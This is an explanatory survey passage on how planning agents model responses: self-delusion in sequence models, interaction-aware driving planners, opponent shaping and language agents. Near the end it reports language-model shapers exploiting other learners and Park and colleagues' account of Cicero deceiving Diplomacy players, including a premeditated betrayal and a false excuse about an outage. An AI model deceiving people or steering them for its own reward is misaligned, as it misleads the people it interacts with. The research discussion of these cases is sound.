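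The faulty network would have done better than the repaired one on an ordinary accuracy test. It scored 13.4% better than a version not given the car's plan on a measure of how probable the forecasts made the recorded paths, while the repaired network scored only 4.8% better. Tang and colleagues argue that conditional models always score better on recordings, because the recorded drivers were reacting to each other. Some of the 10% improvement that Tolstaya and colleagues reported may therefore be hindsight, though their figures do not show how much. The proposed remedy is a benchmark that compares accuracy only among models for which the later segments contribute almost nothing.

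Passing this test is only a basic requirement, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, since a planner may evaluate paths that hardly any recorded driver took. The test also would not have caught the error about merging, because a network can predict reactions strictly in time order and still learn from the recordings that 88% of drivers yield to a car that merges.

### Taking one's own actions as evidence

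A network that predicts traffic step by step can also go wrong because it bases each forecast on a past that includes its own earlier moves. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in *sequence models*, which predict each item in a series from those before it. Language models are the best-known kind.

In the smallest example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is, so in its data the opened box always contains the prize. The model then has to choose a box without information about where the prize is. It picks one at random but treats the choice as if the expert had made it, so it predicts the prize with certainty when the correct probability is 1/2. They call this error a self-delusion.

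The same mistake affects an agent's belief about a hidden type k after it has taken action a and seen the result o:

Action treated as an observation: P(k | a, o) ∝ P(k) · P(a | k) · P(o | k, a)

Action treated as an intervention: P(k | do(a), o) ∝ P(k) · P(o | k, a)

The factor P(a | k) belongs in the calculation if whoever chose the action knew k, but not if the agent chose it without knowing k. On the road with courteous and hurried drivers, people merged in front of 90% of the courteous ones and 10% of the hurried ones. If a car treats its own merge as if one of those people had chosen it, it becomes 90% sure that the driver is courteous as soon as it starts to merge. A second move with the same association makes the car 99% sure. The probing car in the last section also went from 50% to 90%, but only because the driver had braked, whereas this driver has not yet done anything.

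Ortega and colleagues also had a model imitate an expert at choosing among five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the rest. The expert usually chose the best machine, but the model did not know which one that was. The paper shows three runs of 20 rounds for each way of treating the model's past actions. When the model treated its choices as observations, it tended to repeat them, and in two runs it settled mostly on a bad machine. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more machines and moved to the best one in all three runs. These runs illustrate the mechanism but are too few to measure how often it occurs.

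To prevent self-delusion, Ortega and colleagues let the model act during training and then ask the expert what they would have done at that point. Training corrects the model towards the expert's answer but treats the model's own action as an intervention. This requires an expert who can respond to the model's actions, and learning the same thing from recordings alone was still an open problem. If the model's choice differs from the recorded one, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the model's choice may involve a different hidden type, so even a data set containing every possible sequence would not solve the problem.

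### When the two predictions coincide

An agent can sometimes learn human responses from recordings alone. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) states that conditional and interventional predictions are the same if the agent conditions on its action and the full state, and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome. For a plan with several steps, both conditions must hold at each step, and each forecast may use only what has already happened. The recordings must also contain enough examples of the action in the situation at hand.

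In the example with two types of driver, the predictions would be the same if the sensors recorded the nod or the wave, or if people had merged without regard to who was behind them. Ortega and colleagues note that the difference is small when the agent's observations are very informative about the hidden variable. If a driver's speed and following distance reveal her type almost perfectly, a network that takes them into account can learn little more about her type from the car's own move.

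If the recordings do not include an action, a model may have to predict its effects by combining what it has learned about simpler actions. Madapathi tested this in simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables, where a planner had to avoid actions with unsafe consequences. One model learned a separate rule for each variable. For pairs of actions that never occurred together in training, its rate of unsafe choices in the 10-variable systems was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is a planner that knows the true system and 1 is a planner that ignores the effects of its actions. The best of the other models scored 0.28. But when the same design had to learn its own internal variables instead of using the observed ones, its score rose to 0.73, worse than the other models. A model of drivers would face this harder task, because sensors cannot directly measure traits such as courtesy. The experiments involved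 no people, and the paper withdraws a much larger safety improvement claimed in its first version.

### Planning with a generative traffic model

Planners from 2026 use networks that generate traffic in the way a language model generates text, one short movement at a time. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) combined such a network, called SMART, with a planner that works by trial and error in simulation. In each planning cycle, the planner

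1. takes its current sequence of steering and acceleration commands and adds random changes to produce many candidate plans;
2. groups similar candidates and picks one representative of each group;
3. has SMART generate several possible futures for the surrounding traffic around each representative plan;
4. estimates the probability of a collision from these futures, giving more weight to the more plausible ones, and calculates a cost S for each candidate, which also covers its speed and its distance from the intended route;
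5. averages the candidates, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−S/β), and carries out the first command of the result.

The number β sets how much more weight the planner gives to plans with lower penalties. If β = 1 and three candidate plans have penalties of 2, 3 and 6, their weights are 72%, 27% and 1%.

In step 3, each forecast movement depends only on the part of the plan that has already happened, as in the formula for P(h | do(a)). This rules out hindsight but not self-delusion, because SMART learned from recorded traffic and the car's planned moves enter its history like anyone else's. In one of Mustafa and colleagues' examples, an assertive plan raises the predicted probability that a neighbouring driver is cooperative. We can't tell from the example whether this is a sound forecast of his reaction or whether the network has learned that people push in where others are going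 to let them.

The planner also probes other drivers without any explicit reward for learning about them. If a plan would make a driver's intention clear early, the generated futures spread over less of the road. This usually lowers the estimated risk of collision, which makes the planner more likely to choose that plan.

Mustafa and colleagues compared the planner with four simpler versions that used the same network. They simulated each scenario 20 times, with other drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

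| Planner | Lane changes completed | Collisions, on-ramp | Collisions, left turn | Deadlocks, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-plan | 37.5% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Forecast based only on the previous plan | 56.25% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| One predicted reaction per candidate | 62.5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Several reactions, fixed probabilities | 56.25% | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| Full planner | 75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

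The on-ramp results bear most directly on overconfidence. Three of the simpler versions that took the car's plan into account crashed more often than the one that predicted first and planned afterwards. Mustafa and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards expecting others to yield. Such planners treat the car as the leader and others as followers, and a follower usually avoids a collision by giving way. The full planner had no collisions and took about 8 seconds to merge, compared with 11.5 for predict-then-plan.

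In these simulations, the full planner reduced the effects of the bias, but the sample is small. A planner that crashed 14% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting through 20 runs without a collision. The lane-change figures are all multiples of one sixteenth, so they evidently come from fewer than 20 runs. Every version used the same network, so the improvement came from weighing several possible reactions and updating their probabilities over the course of the plan. The network's own bias was unchanged. Such a planner allows for the 12% of drivers who refuse to yield in the recordings, but it cannot detect that the real share is 40%.

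### One forecast for each intention

The INTERACT planner of Distelzweig and colleagues also uses SMART, but runs it far less often. It starts with five plans, called anchors, which combine different lanes and speeds. For each anchor, SMART generates one forecast of the surrounding traffic. After every step, the planner replaces the movement SMART generated for the car with the anchor's movement. Distelzweig and colleagues call this exact conditioning, but in Tang and colleagues' terms it is an intervention on a joint model of traffic, because the car's later moves do not affect the forecast of people's earlier moves.

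The planner then improves each anchor against its own forecast. To keep the forecast relevant, it maximises

score of the plan − λ × average distance from the anchor.

The approach assumes that people react to what a car is evidently trying to do rather than to the exact path it takes. When the researchers set λ to zero, the car made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time margin from other vehicles fell by more than 6 points out of 100. The planner was exploiting predicted reactions to a plan it was no longer following. A positive λ limits this problem but does not remove it if a small change in the car's path can abruptly change how people react. For example, the driver in the last section who brakes only when a car is 0.8 metres into her lane would react differently to two plans with the same intention if only one took the car that far.

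Distelzweig and colleagues also measured how much it helps to forecast a separate reaction to each plan. Accounting for the car's own influence in this way made almost no difference on a general set of difficult scenarios, where the planner scored 0.14 points higher when SMART ignored the anchors. It helped on 30 lane-change scenarios, where the car needed other drivers to make room. Ignoring the anchors there lowered the planner's score by 4.36 points, mainly because the car made less progress.

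Unlike Mustafa and colleagues' planner, INTERACT considers only one predicted future for each anchor, so it has no direct way to allow for a driver who might either yield or refuse. In the on-ramp tests, a planner that also relied on a single predicted reaction collided in a fifth of runs. That planner differed from INTERACT in other ways, so we can't infer INTERACT's collision rate from this result, but it is a reason to test INTERACT with uncooperative drivers.

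### What simulation can show about real people

Both planners drove in nuPlan, and their results depend on how its simulated drivers behave. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes nuPlan's two modes. In the non-reactive mode, other vehicles replay their recorded paths whatever the planner's car does, so they never make room for it. In the reactive mode, they follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, which sometimes produces unnatural behaviour.

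*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces these rule-based drivers with neural-network drivers trained on data. In one example, a rule-based driver approaching from the right always takes priority and does not respond to the car, while the learned driver yields. Changing the drivers also affects planners' scores. A basic rule-following planner dropped from 72 to 71 on one set of scenarios and from 62 to 57 on another.

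Simulated drivers learned from the same kind of recordings as the planner's forecasts may contain the same error, so more lifelike drivers do not necessarily make a better test of influence. A simulated driver might yield to 88% of merges because the network has learned to associate merges with courteous drivers. The planner's forecast would then look perfectly accurate in simulation, and the error would appear only on a real road. Mustafa and colleagues' simpler drivers have an advantage because the researchers set how cooperative each one was, independently of what the car did. A planner that wrongly treats its own merging as evidence that other drivers are courteous could fail that test.

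Such a test can reveal that a planner is overconfident, but the researchers still have to choose the mix of drivers. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recommends learning how real people respond to actions absent from the recordings by stating causal assumptions explicitly and, where possible, supporting them with evidence such as controlled or natural experiments.

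In a controlled experiment on the road with two types of driver, the car would merge at random moments, regardless of which type was behind it. A little over 200 attempts would normally be enough to show that the success rate of 0.6 is below the 2/3 the car needs. About 85 of those attempts would fail, each in front of a driver who had not agreed to take part.

A natural experiment avoids this problem. Where a lane ends, people have to merge beside whoever happens to be there, so recordings from such places should contain the ordinary mix of courteous and hurried drivers. But drivers who can see that the lane is ending may be more willing to let somebody in, and developers would have to allow for that before applying the results to an open road.

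## How should an agent represent people who adapt and who predict it in turn?

Sagheb and colleagues had people share simulated roads with a car that planned as the leader in a leader-follower game. Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. The car earned reward for slowing the participant down without a collision, while participants scored points for making progress and avoiding crashes. Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter and then choosing whether to yield or try to pass. Another ten drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals.

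The car influenced people at first but then lost much of its effect. In the last encounter, online participants passed it significantly more often than in the first, and in-person drivers got significantly further along the road. The in-person change appeared in all three settings, but the online change was not significant at the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded even at the start.

Some of this change may have come from ordinary practice. People first drove alone until they reached expert scores, but driving on an empty road doesn't teach anyone how to get around another car. There was also no comparison group that met a car whose objective didn't include slowing them down. Whatever the cause, the car's response model was wrong by the end, because it predicted the same reaction in every encounter.

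### The cost of assuming that reactions stay the same

An attempt by the merging car from the first section is worth 30p − 20 when the driver yields with probability p. Suppose p is 0.8 at the first meeting and each merge lowers it by 0.05. The first four merges are worth 4, 2.5, 1 and −0.5, while a fixed response model predicts 4 every time.

Suppose also that p recovers by 0.05, up to a maximum of 0.8, whenever the car waits. The table compares three cars that each meet the same driver ten times.

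| What the car knows | What it does | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Only that p was 0.8 at the start | Merges every time | −27.5 |
| The current p, but not how its actions change p | Merges three times running, then every other time | 10.5 |
| The current p and how its actions change p | Merges every other time, and also in the last encounter | 22.5 |

The car in the middle row always has an accurate forecast, yet it earns less than half as much as the car in the last row. It merges whenever an attempt brings an immediate gain, which keeps the driver's willingness to yield low. The car in the last row merges in both of the final two encounters because its planning horizon ends there. It ignores the disadvantage this creates for the next car that meets the driver.

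### Learning a hidden strategy from experience

To plan like the car in the last row, an agent has to know how its behaviour changes a disposition it cannot see. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for a robot to learn this from repeated interactions. It assumes that the other agent keeps one latent strategy, z, during an interaction and may switch afterwards, depending on what happened.

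Let τᵢ be the robot's record of interaction i, which includes the states it saw, its own actions and its rewards. The method trains two neural networks together:

- an encoder, which turns τᵢ into a forecast of the next strategy, zᵢ₊₁;
- a decoder, which takes zᵢ₊₁ and predicts the states and rewards that follow from the robot's actions in interaction i + 1.

Training adjusts both networks to make the recorded states and rewards as probable as possible, and it doesn't require anyone to label the strategies. The decoder receives information about the previous interaction only through z, here a list of eight numbers, so the encoder has to fit whatever matters for the next interaction into those numbers.

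A policy network then chooses the robot's actions from the current state and z. Training maximises

Σ γⁱ E[Rᵢ], summed over the interactions i,

where Rᵢ is the robot's total reward in interaction i and γ, a number below 1, gives later interactions less weight. No term in this objective rewards influence. The robot learns to influence the other agent only because some of that agent's strategies earn the robot more reward than others.

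The air-hockey robot from the first section learned in this way. It blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, while a standard learner without z guarded one half of the table and blocked 44%. In a simulated chase, a robot had to reach an invisible target on a circle. After each round, the target moved one step clockwise if the robot had finished inside the circle and one step anticlockwise if it had finished outside. A robot trained on one round at a time went straight to the target. A robot trained across rounds learned to stop short or overshoot, which kept the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point.

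The only human opponent was an expert who practised for 10 minutes and then took 40 shots. The robot that anticipated shots without trying to steer them blocked 29, and the standard learner blocked 18. This person aimed away from the last block, as the robot opponent had, so the test shows that the method can cope with a person's imperfect aim. It didn't test whether the method can follow a person who invents new strategies. The steering version had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which often failed when a human shot went slightly astray.

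A follow-up, *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021), gives the robot a second aim of keeping the other agent's strategy stable. A weight β sets how much this aim counts, and at β = 1 it is the only one. The petition forecaster that announced 1.0 also benefited from making people more predictable, but its designers had not asked for that.

### Letting the rules of reaction change

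In Xie and colleagues' model, z changes according to rules that stay the same. Sagheb and colleagues let those rules change too. Their human model has three parts:

h = π(s, z)

z′ = g(s, a, h, z, φ)

φ′ = G(s, a, h, φ)

The first line is the response rule, which gives the person's action h in state s when their disposition is z. The second gives the short-term change in that disposition after the robot's action a. This change depends on φ, the person's current way of reacting to the robot. The third gives the long-term change in φ, as when a driver who used to yield starts to block the car.

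The robot sees the state and the person's actions but not z or φ. It keeps a probability for each combination of z and φ and updates these probabilities after each of the person's actions. When it evaluates an action, it considers the immediate reward, the effect on the person's later behavior, and what the person's reaction would reveal about z and φ. This is a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a planning problem in which some variables are visible and others are hidden.

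Sagheb and colleagues show that earlier methods are simplifications of this one. If z is the robot's upcoming plan and there is no φ, the result is the follower model. If φ never changes and the robot assumes it will discover all the hidden variables at the next step, the result is a latent-strategy method. A robot that makes this assumption never probes, because it expects to learn the hidden variables whatever it does.

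The distinction between z and φ is less fundamental than it looks, because G is a fixed rule and the two together amount to one larger hidden strategy that changes in a fixed way. Designers still have to assume, or learn from data, how people change. In one simulation, the driver began to act as the leader once the car had merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, and went back to following after a crash. The robot used a φ with exactly these two values, leading and following, so its advantage over a fixed follower model in 100 encounters is unsurprising, and the studies with people are more informative.

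### Tests with a drone and a driving simulator

In the first of these studies, 11 participants walked back and forth across a room to collect blocks for a tower while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. Each person met a drone with the follower model 25 times and a drone with a simplified version of the new framework 25 times. In the simplified version, φ was the person's estimate of the drone's reward, and the drone maximised

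its total reward + λ · H(φ at the next step),

where H measures uncertainty and λ sets how much it counts. The drone therefore earned more by keeping people unsure of what it was trying to do. In practice, it switched at random between yielding early and yielding only when the person was close.

The follower-model drone spent significantly more time backing away from people. The study gives only weak evidence that this drone's influence wore off, because although it backed away more in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, the increase was not significant (p = 0.09). People may also have yielded to the other drone because they were wary of an erratic machine flying near them.

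The second study is stronger because it separates the framework's effect from that of randomness. Twenty participants drove in a simulator 60 times with each of three versions of an autonomous car: one using the follower model, one using the follower model with random noise added to its actions, and one using the full framework. Participants made significantly less progress with the full framework than with either of the others, both on a highway and at an intersection. The full framework also caused fewer collisions at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy version on the highway.

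So a car that models how people adapt can keep influencing them for longer than one that doesn't. But the car earned reward for slowing participants down, and they scored points for progress, so they did worse when it succeeded. They also rated this car as harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more. Sagheb and colleagues give safer driving as a reason to slow people down, but a person who met such a car every day might disagree.

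The framework takes a lot of computation because the planner has to consider both what might happen and how each event would change its beliefs about z and φ. Exact solutions become infeasible as the number of variables grows. Sagheb and colleagues used an approximate solver that samples possible futures for the driving study, and looked only one belief update ahead for the drone. Adding people makes the problem much harder. If z and φ each have two values, there are 4 combinations for one driver and 4⁵ = 1,024 for five. They tested only one person at a time and say it is not yet clear which simplifications would suit a group.

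### Predicting someone who is predicting the agent

The drone modelled what people believed about it. Those people may also have had beliefs about what the drone expected from them, and the drone could have tried to predict those too. This regress has no natural end, so the designer has to decide where to stop.

*Level-k reasoning* stops after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player follows a simple default, a level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player does the same against a level-1 player, and so on. Take the earlier merging game, in which going earns 10 if the other player waits and −20 if both go, while waiting earns 4 if the other player goes and 0 if both wait. Suppose a level-0 player tosses a coin to decide.

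| Level | Expects the other to | Going is worth | Waiting is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go half the time | −5 | 2 | Waits |
| 2 | Wait | 10 | 0 | Goes |
| 3 | Go | −20 | 4 | Waits |
| 4 | Wait | 10 | 0 | Goes |

In this game, each extra step of reasoning reverses the decision. A level-2 car goes because it expects a level-1 driver to wait, but if the driver is also at level 2, both go. More steps improve a car's forecast only if they match the number people actually take. The decision also depends on what a level-0 player is assumed to do. If a level-0 player always waits, the level-1 player goes and the level-2 player waits.

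Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) built the same idea into planning with hidden variables, in the *interactive POMDP*. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a planning problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state and keeps a belief about the rest. In the interactive version, the hidden part includes a model of the other agent and its beliefs. After each step, the planning agent works out what the other agent would have done under each candidate model, what it would have observed, and how its beliefs would have changed.

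The framework stops the regress at level 0, where an agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other people's actions as noise. An agent at level 1 has beliefs about level-0 agents, and each further level adds another layer. The agent can give several models of the other some probability and learn which fits best, as the probing cars did with attentive and distracted drivers. This is more flexible than assuming a single level, but the computation multiplies with each level. With 10 candidate models at each of three levels, the agent has to solve about 10³ = 1,000 ordinary planning problems.

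### Shaping how another agent learns

An agent can also try to influence how another agent learns. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*, though the "opponent" may be a partner. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents a well-known method, LOLA, in which an agent anticipates the other agent's next learning step.

Let x and y be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' expected total rewards. An ordinary learner changes x to increase V₁(x, y), as if y were fixed. A LOLA agent instead increases

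V₁(x, y + Δy), where Δy = η · ∂V₂/∂y.

Δy is the change that the other agent will make if it takes one ordinary learning step of size η. This change depends on x, so the slope that the LOLA agent follows is approximately

∂V₁/∂x + η · (∂V₁/∂y) · (∂²V₂/∂x∂y).

The second term is the gain from the other agent's reaction, as in the slope for the car that planned around a follower. But that car's follower moved straight to her best response, while the other agent here takes only a small step in a better direction.

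An invented example shows what the extra term does. Suppose two agents can do each other favours that cost the giver 1 and are worth 2 to the receiver. Agent 2 does a favour with probability y, and agent 1 returns it with probability x. Then

V₁ = 2y − xy and V₂ = 2xy − y,

so agent 2 gains from doing favours only if x is above 0.5. When x and y are both 0.5, an ordinary learner in agent 1's place follows a slope of −0.5, because returning favours is a cost. It returns fewer of them, and agent 2 then learns to stop. With η = 0.5, LOLA's extra term is 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.5, which makes the slope +1. The LOLA agent returns more favours, and agent 2 learns to do more.

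Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting, but two LOLA agents learned to cooperate by playing tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move, even though each was rewarded only for its own payoff.

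When both agents use LOLA, each wrongly predicts that the other will take an ordinary learning step. An agent could predict a LOLA step instead, but if its partner did the same, both would be wrong again. Foerster and colleagues found no further gain from using this higher-order method against a LOLA agent in the prisoner's dilemma. LOLA's wrong predictions therefore seem to have done little harm in that game, but they may do more in others.

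Some later work looked for pairs of learning rules that predict each other correctly. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) argues that refinements of LOLA still share its main weaknesses. These methods assume that the agent knows the other's learning rule, depend on second derivatives that are hard to estimate, and count only the immediate effect on the other's learning.

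*Model-free opponent shaping* avoids these problems by treating the other agent's learning as part of the environment. The two agents play a series of games, and the other agent updates its policy after each one. The shaper learns from its total reward over the series, without a formula for how the other agent learns, so it can learn to give up reward in the first game to gain more in the fifth. But these methods, too, often implicitly assume that the other agent isn't also a shaper.

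### Opponent shaping with language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the model-free approach to language models. They had two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, play simple games by producing one letter for each move. Each series consisted of five 20-round games. One copy, an ordinary learner, received the last round's moves and was updated after every game. The other copy, the shaper, also received a running count of past outcomes and was updated only after the whole series.

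In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners defected and earned 1 per round each. Against a shaper, the ordinary learner earned 0.10 and the shaper 3.96, which is close to the most it could earn. The shaper began with a high rate of cooperation, quickly reduced it to a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing.

The merge has the same structure as chicken, another of the games, in which each player wants the other to give way. Two ordinary learners always settled into one of them giving way, and earned 2 each on average. The shaper stopped giving way early in training and the other model learned to yield, so the shaper earned 2.98 and the other model earned 1.01. A car that always pushed in could likewise train other learners to yield.

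Shaping can also help the agent being shaped, depending on what the shaper is rewarded for. In a stag hunt, both players do best if they choose the riskier option together. Pairs of ordinary learners settled on the safe option in 90% of runs and earned 1.30 each on average, while a shaper and an ordinary learner chose the risky option together and earned 3.96 each. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the shaper earned most from mutual cooperation, the ordinary learner's reward rose from 1 to 2.86.

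These experiments are weak evidence about people. The exploited learner in the prisoner's dilemma would have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. In matching pennies, where a player who chooses at random breaks even, the learner lost nearly every round. A learner that has become almost certain of its next move rarely tries anything else, which may explain why the exploitation continued. People would probably notice much sooner that they were being exploited. Garcia Segura and colleagues also point out that they tested only one small model, in two-choice games and without conversation. Larger models that can negotiate may behave differently, whether as shapers or as targets.

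### Agents that predict their own actions

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) try to handle mutual prediction without stopping after a set number of steps. They look for predictions that are consistent with each other, much as the newspaper looked for a forecast that would still be correct after people read it.

An ordinary planner predicts how the world will respond to each of its possible actions, and treats its own decision-making as separate from that world. Meulemans and colleagues' agent instead considers hypotheses about a universe that contains both itself and everyone else. It predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and updates its hypotheses using both. Its choices can therefore be evidence about what similar agents will do.

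In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. If an agent believes that the other player's choice will match its own with probability q, it expects 3q from cooperating and q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q from defecting, so cooperating is better when q is above 2/3. Against an exact copy, q is 1, so the agent cooperates. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention would defect even against its copy, because defecting gets it 1 more whatever the other player does.

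With an exact copy, the same decision process produces both choices. This differs from the self-delusion in the last section, where the car had not seen the signals that led the recorded drivers to merge. Philosophers still disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what the other player will do, since the choice does not cause the other player to cooperate. Even those who accept this reasoning require the two decision processes to be truly similar. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that the similarity can come from a shared origin, as with two AI systems built on the same model, or from separate agents arriving at the same solution to a problem. The reasoning is therefore better justified between two cars with the same software than between a car and a human driver.

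The main results assume a *grain of truth*, meaning that each agent's hypotheses include the true one. Each agent's predictions then converge on the truth, even while everyone keeps learning, and each agent ends up acting almost optimally given its own beliefs. But this assumption is hard to satisfy when agents predict each other, because an agent complicated enough to model all the agents in its hypotheses may be too complicated to be included in theirs.

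To get around this, Meulemans and colleagues use a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will do, even if that program consults the same device. It can randomise when a definite answer would contradict itself. Their ideal agent, which no real computer could run, starts with every computable universe as a possibility and gives simpler ones more probability. The theory shows that consistent mutual prediction is possible in principle, and they discuss its implications for current AI models, which also predict both actions and observations. It does not provide a method for finding such predictions in a car that has only a few milliseconds to plan.

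### Staying close to what others expect

A cheaper way to deal with being predicted is to do what others expect. Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, add this aim to a predict-then-plan system. The agent uses its prediction model on itself as well as on the others, and treats the result as an estimate of what they expect it to do. It then minimises

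Σ [Jₖ + γᵏ λ KL(qₖ ‖ pₖ)], summed over the steps k of the plan.

Jₖ is the ordinary loss at step k, and λ sets how much predictability matters. KL measures how far the planned position, written as a narrow distribution qₖ, is from the predicted one, pₖ. If both are bell curves with the same spread σ and centres a distance d apart, KL is d²/(2σ²). With σ = 1 metre, a plan 1 metre from the expected position adds a penalty of λ/2, and one 2 metres away adds 2λ. The factor γᵏ gives later steps less weight, because others will update their forecasts before the agent reaches those steps.

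This helps most when several outcomes are equally good and the agents only need to settle on the same one. In simulated traffic, two robot cars sometimes hesitated, each predicted that the other would keep hesitating, and neither moved. Without the predictability term, they got stuck in 30% of T-junction runs and 73% of lane-merge runs. With λ at 2.5 or 5, they never got stuck in 30 runs of either scenario. The merging car consistently gave way, as human drivers typically do, because the prediction model had learned this custom from data.

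Too much predictability can prevent an agent from reaching its goal. In another simulation, a robot's goal was one of two places, but an observer was 70% sure that it was heading for the other. When λ was very high, the robot moved as the observer expected. This strengthened the observer's belief and further increased the penalty for turning towards the goal, so the robot never reached it.

Chiva Gil and colleagues also placed a car in recorded scenes of human traffic, 30 times in each of four scenarios. Without the predictability term, it collided in 27% to 87% of runs. With λ = 75 it never collided, but with λ = 120 it collided in 23% of runs in one scenario. The other drivers followed their recorded paths and never reacted to the car. The result therefore shows that the car was safer when it drove more like the person it had replaced, but not how people would respond to a more predictable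 car.

The method also assumes that everyone has roughly the same prediction model. Chiva Gil and colleagues think this would be feasible for robots in one warehouse, or for cars whose makers agree on a common standard. But people have their own expectations, which a model trained on human driving can only approximate.

This planner and Sagheb and colleagues' drone treat predictability in opposite ways because their objectives differ. The drone was designed to get people to give way, and people who could anticipate it had less reason to. The robot cars mostly had to settle who would go first. Most driving involves both conflict and coordination, and a predictable car may lose out where interests conflict. If drivers learn that a merging car always gives way, as the robot cars did in simulation, they may stop making room for it.

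## How do language agents anticipate the effects of their words?

A language agent is an agent built on a language model. It affects people mostly by writing to them, so its response model has to predict how a person would react to each message it might send, whether with a reply, a purchase or a change of mind.

Language models are trained to predict text, but a model that accurately predicts what a person will say next can still be wrong about what a given message will cause. If a phone company's staff offer discounts mainly to customers who have threatened to leave, a model trained on the chat logs may wrongly predict that a discount will lead to a cancellation, much as the recorded merges led to the car's wrong predictions.

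Some language agents plan their messages using an explicit forecast of how the listener will respond, and others learn by talking to a simulated person. In an ordinary chat assistant, any representation of the user is spread through the neural network, and researchers have to look for it.

### Planning a message around a forecast

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then everyone moves at once. No promise is binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, presented Cicero, a system that played the game by combining a language model with a planner. To write to another player, Cicero

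1. predicted every player's moves from the board and from its conversations with them;
2. chose its own best move against those predictions;
3. picked, from the moves the other player seemed likely to make, the one that would help Cicero most;
4. wrote candidate messages to fit this pair of moves, which Bakhtin and colleagues call an intent;
5. predicted everyone's moves again after each candidate message, and dropped the candidates that made its own move worth less.

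The predictions started from a network that imitated human players. It gave τ(a), the probability that a person would choose move a after the conversation so far. Copying people's habits was not enough, because such a network can pick up accidental correlations between what players write and what they do. Cicero therefore assumed that each player also cares how good a move is for them:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

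Q(a) is the value of move a to that player, given what the others will probably do, and λ sets how closely the forecast follows the imitation network. If τ were the same for every move, this would be the noisily rational model with β = 1/λ. Because each player's best move depends on the others', the planner updated all the forecasts repeatedly and averaged the results.

Suppose England has agreed to retreat, and people who write such messages retreat 80% of the time. Retreating is worth 1 to England and attacking is worth 2. With λ = 1, the formula gives a 60% chance that England will retreat. With λ = 0.5, the chance falls to 35% because the formula now gives more weight to England's interests than to its words. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero proposed a truce to England. Cicero estimated an 85% chance of a retreat when England agreed, and about a 90% chance of an attack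 when England replied with hostility.

Step 5 is a response model for words because the forecast depends on the message Cicero is considering. In a test on 127 situations, experts preferred the messages that passed this filter to those it rejected 62% of the time, so the filter helped, but its choices often differed from theirs. It also covered only the current turn, so Cicero did not model how a message might affect its relationship with another player later in the game.

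Cicero played 40 games in an online league, where the other players did not know one of them was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero won mainly because it chose better moves, so these scores do not show that it was good at choosing its words. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 180 games among copies of Cicero. Copies that could discuss moves gained only about 0.2 more supply centres, the territories that decide the game, than copies that sent random messages from old games, and the difference could easily have been chance. Copies playing France gained 2.8 more than copies playing Russia. The paper also reports 24 games with people, of which Cicero won 20. Players gave their planned moves before each negotiation, and counted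 as persuaded if they switched to a move that someone had suggested. By this measure, 21.1% of people's attempts to persuade each other succeeded, compared with 10.9% of Cicero's attempts to persuade people.

### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues searched the game records and disagreed in *AI Deception* (2023). In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend them if anyone invaded there, and told Germany it was ready. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because the plan with Germany came first. In another game, Cicero explained a ten-minute outage by telling a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

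In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Meta's team, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero might change its mind about a move it had discussed, but denied that it intentionally lied to mislead opponents.

The two sides use different definitions. Park and colleagues count a system as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whatever its designers intended. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero as deceptive, using a definition based on what a system causes people to accept.

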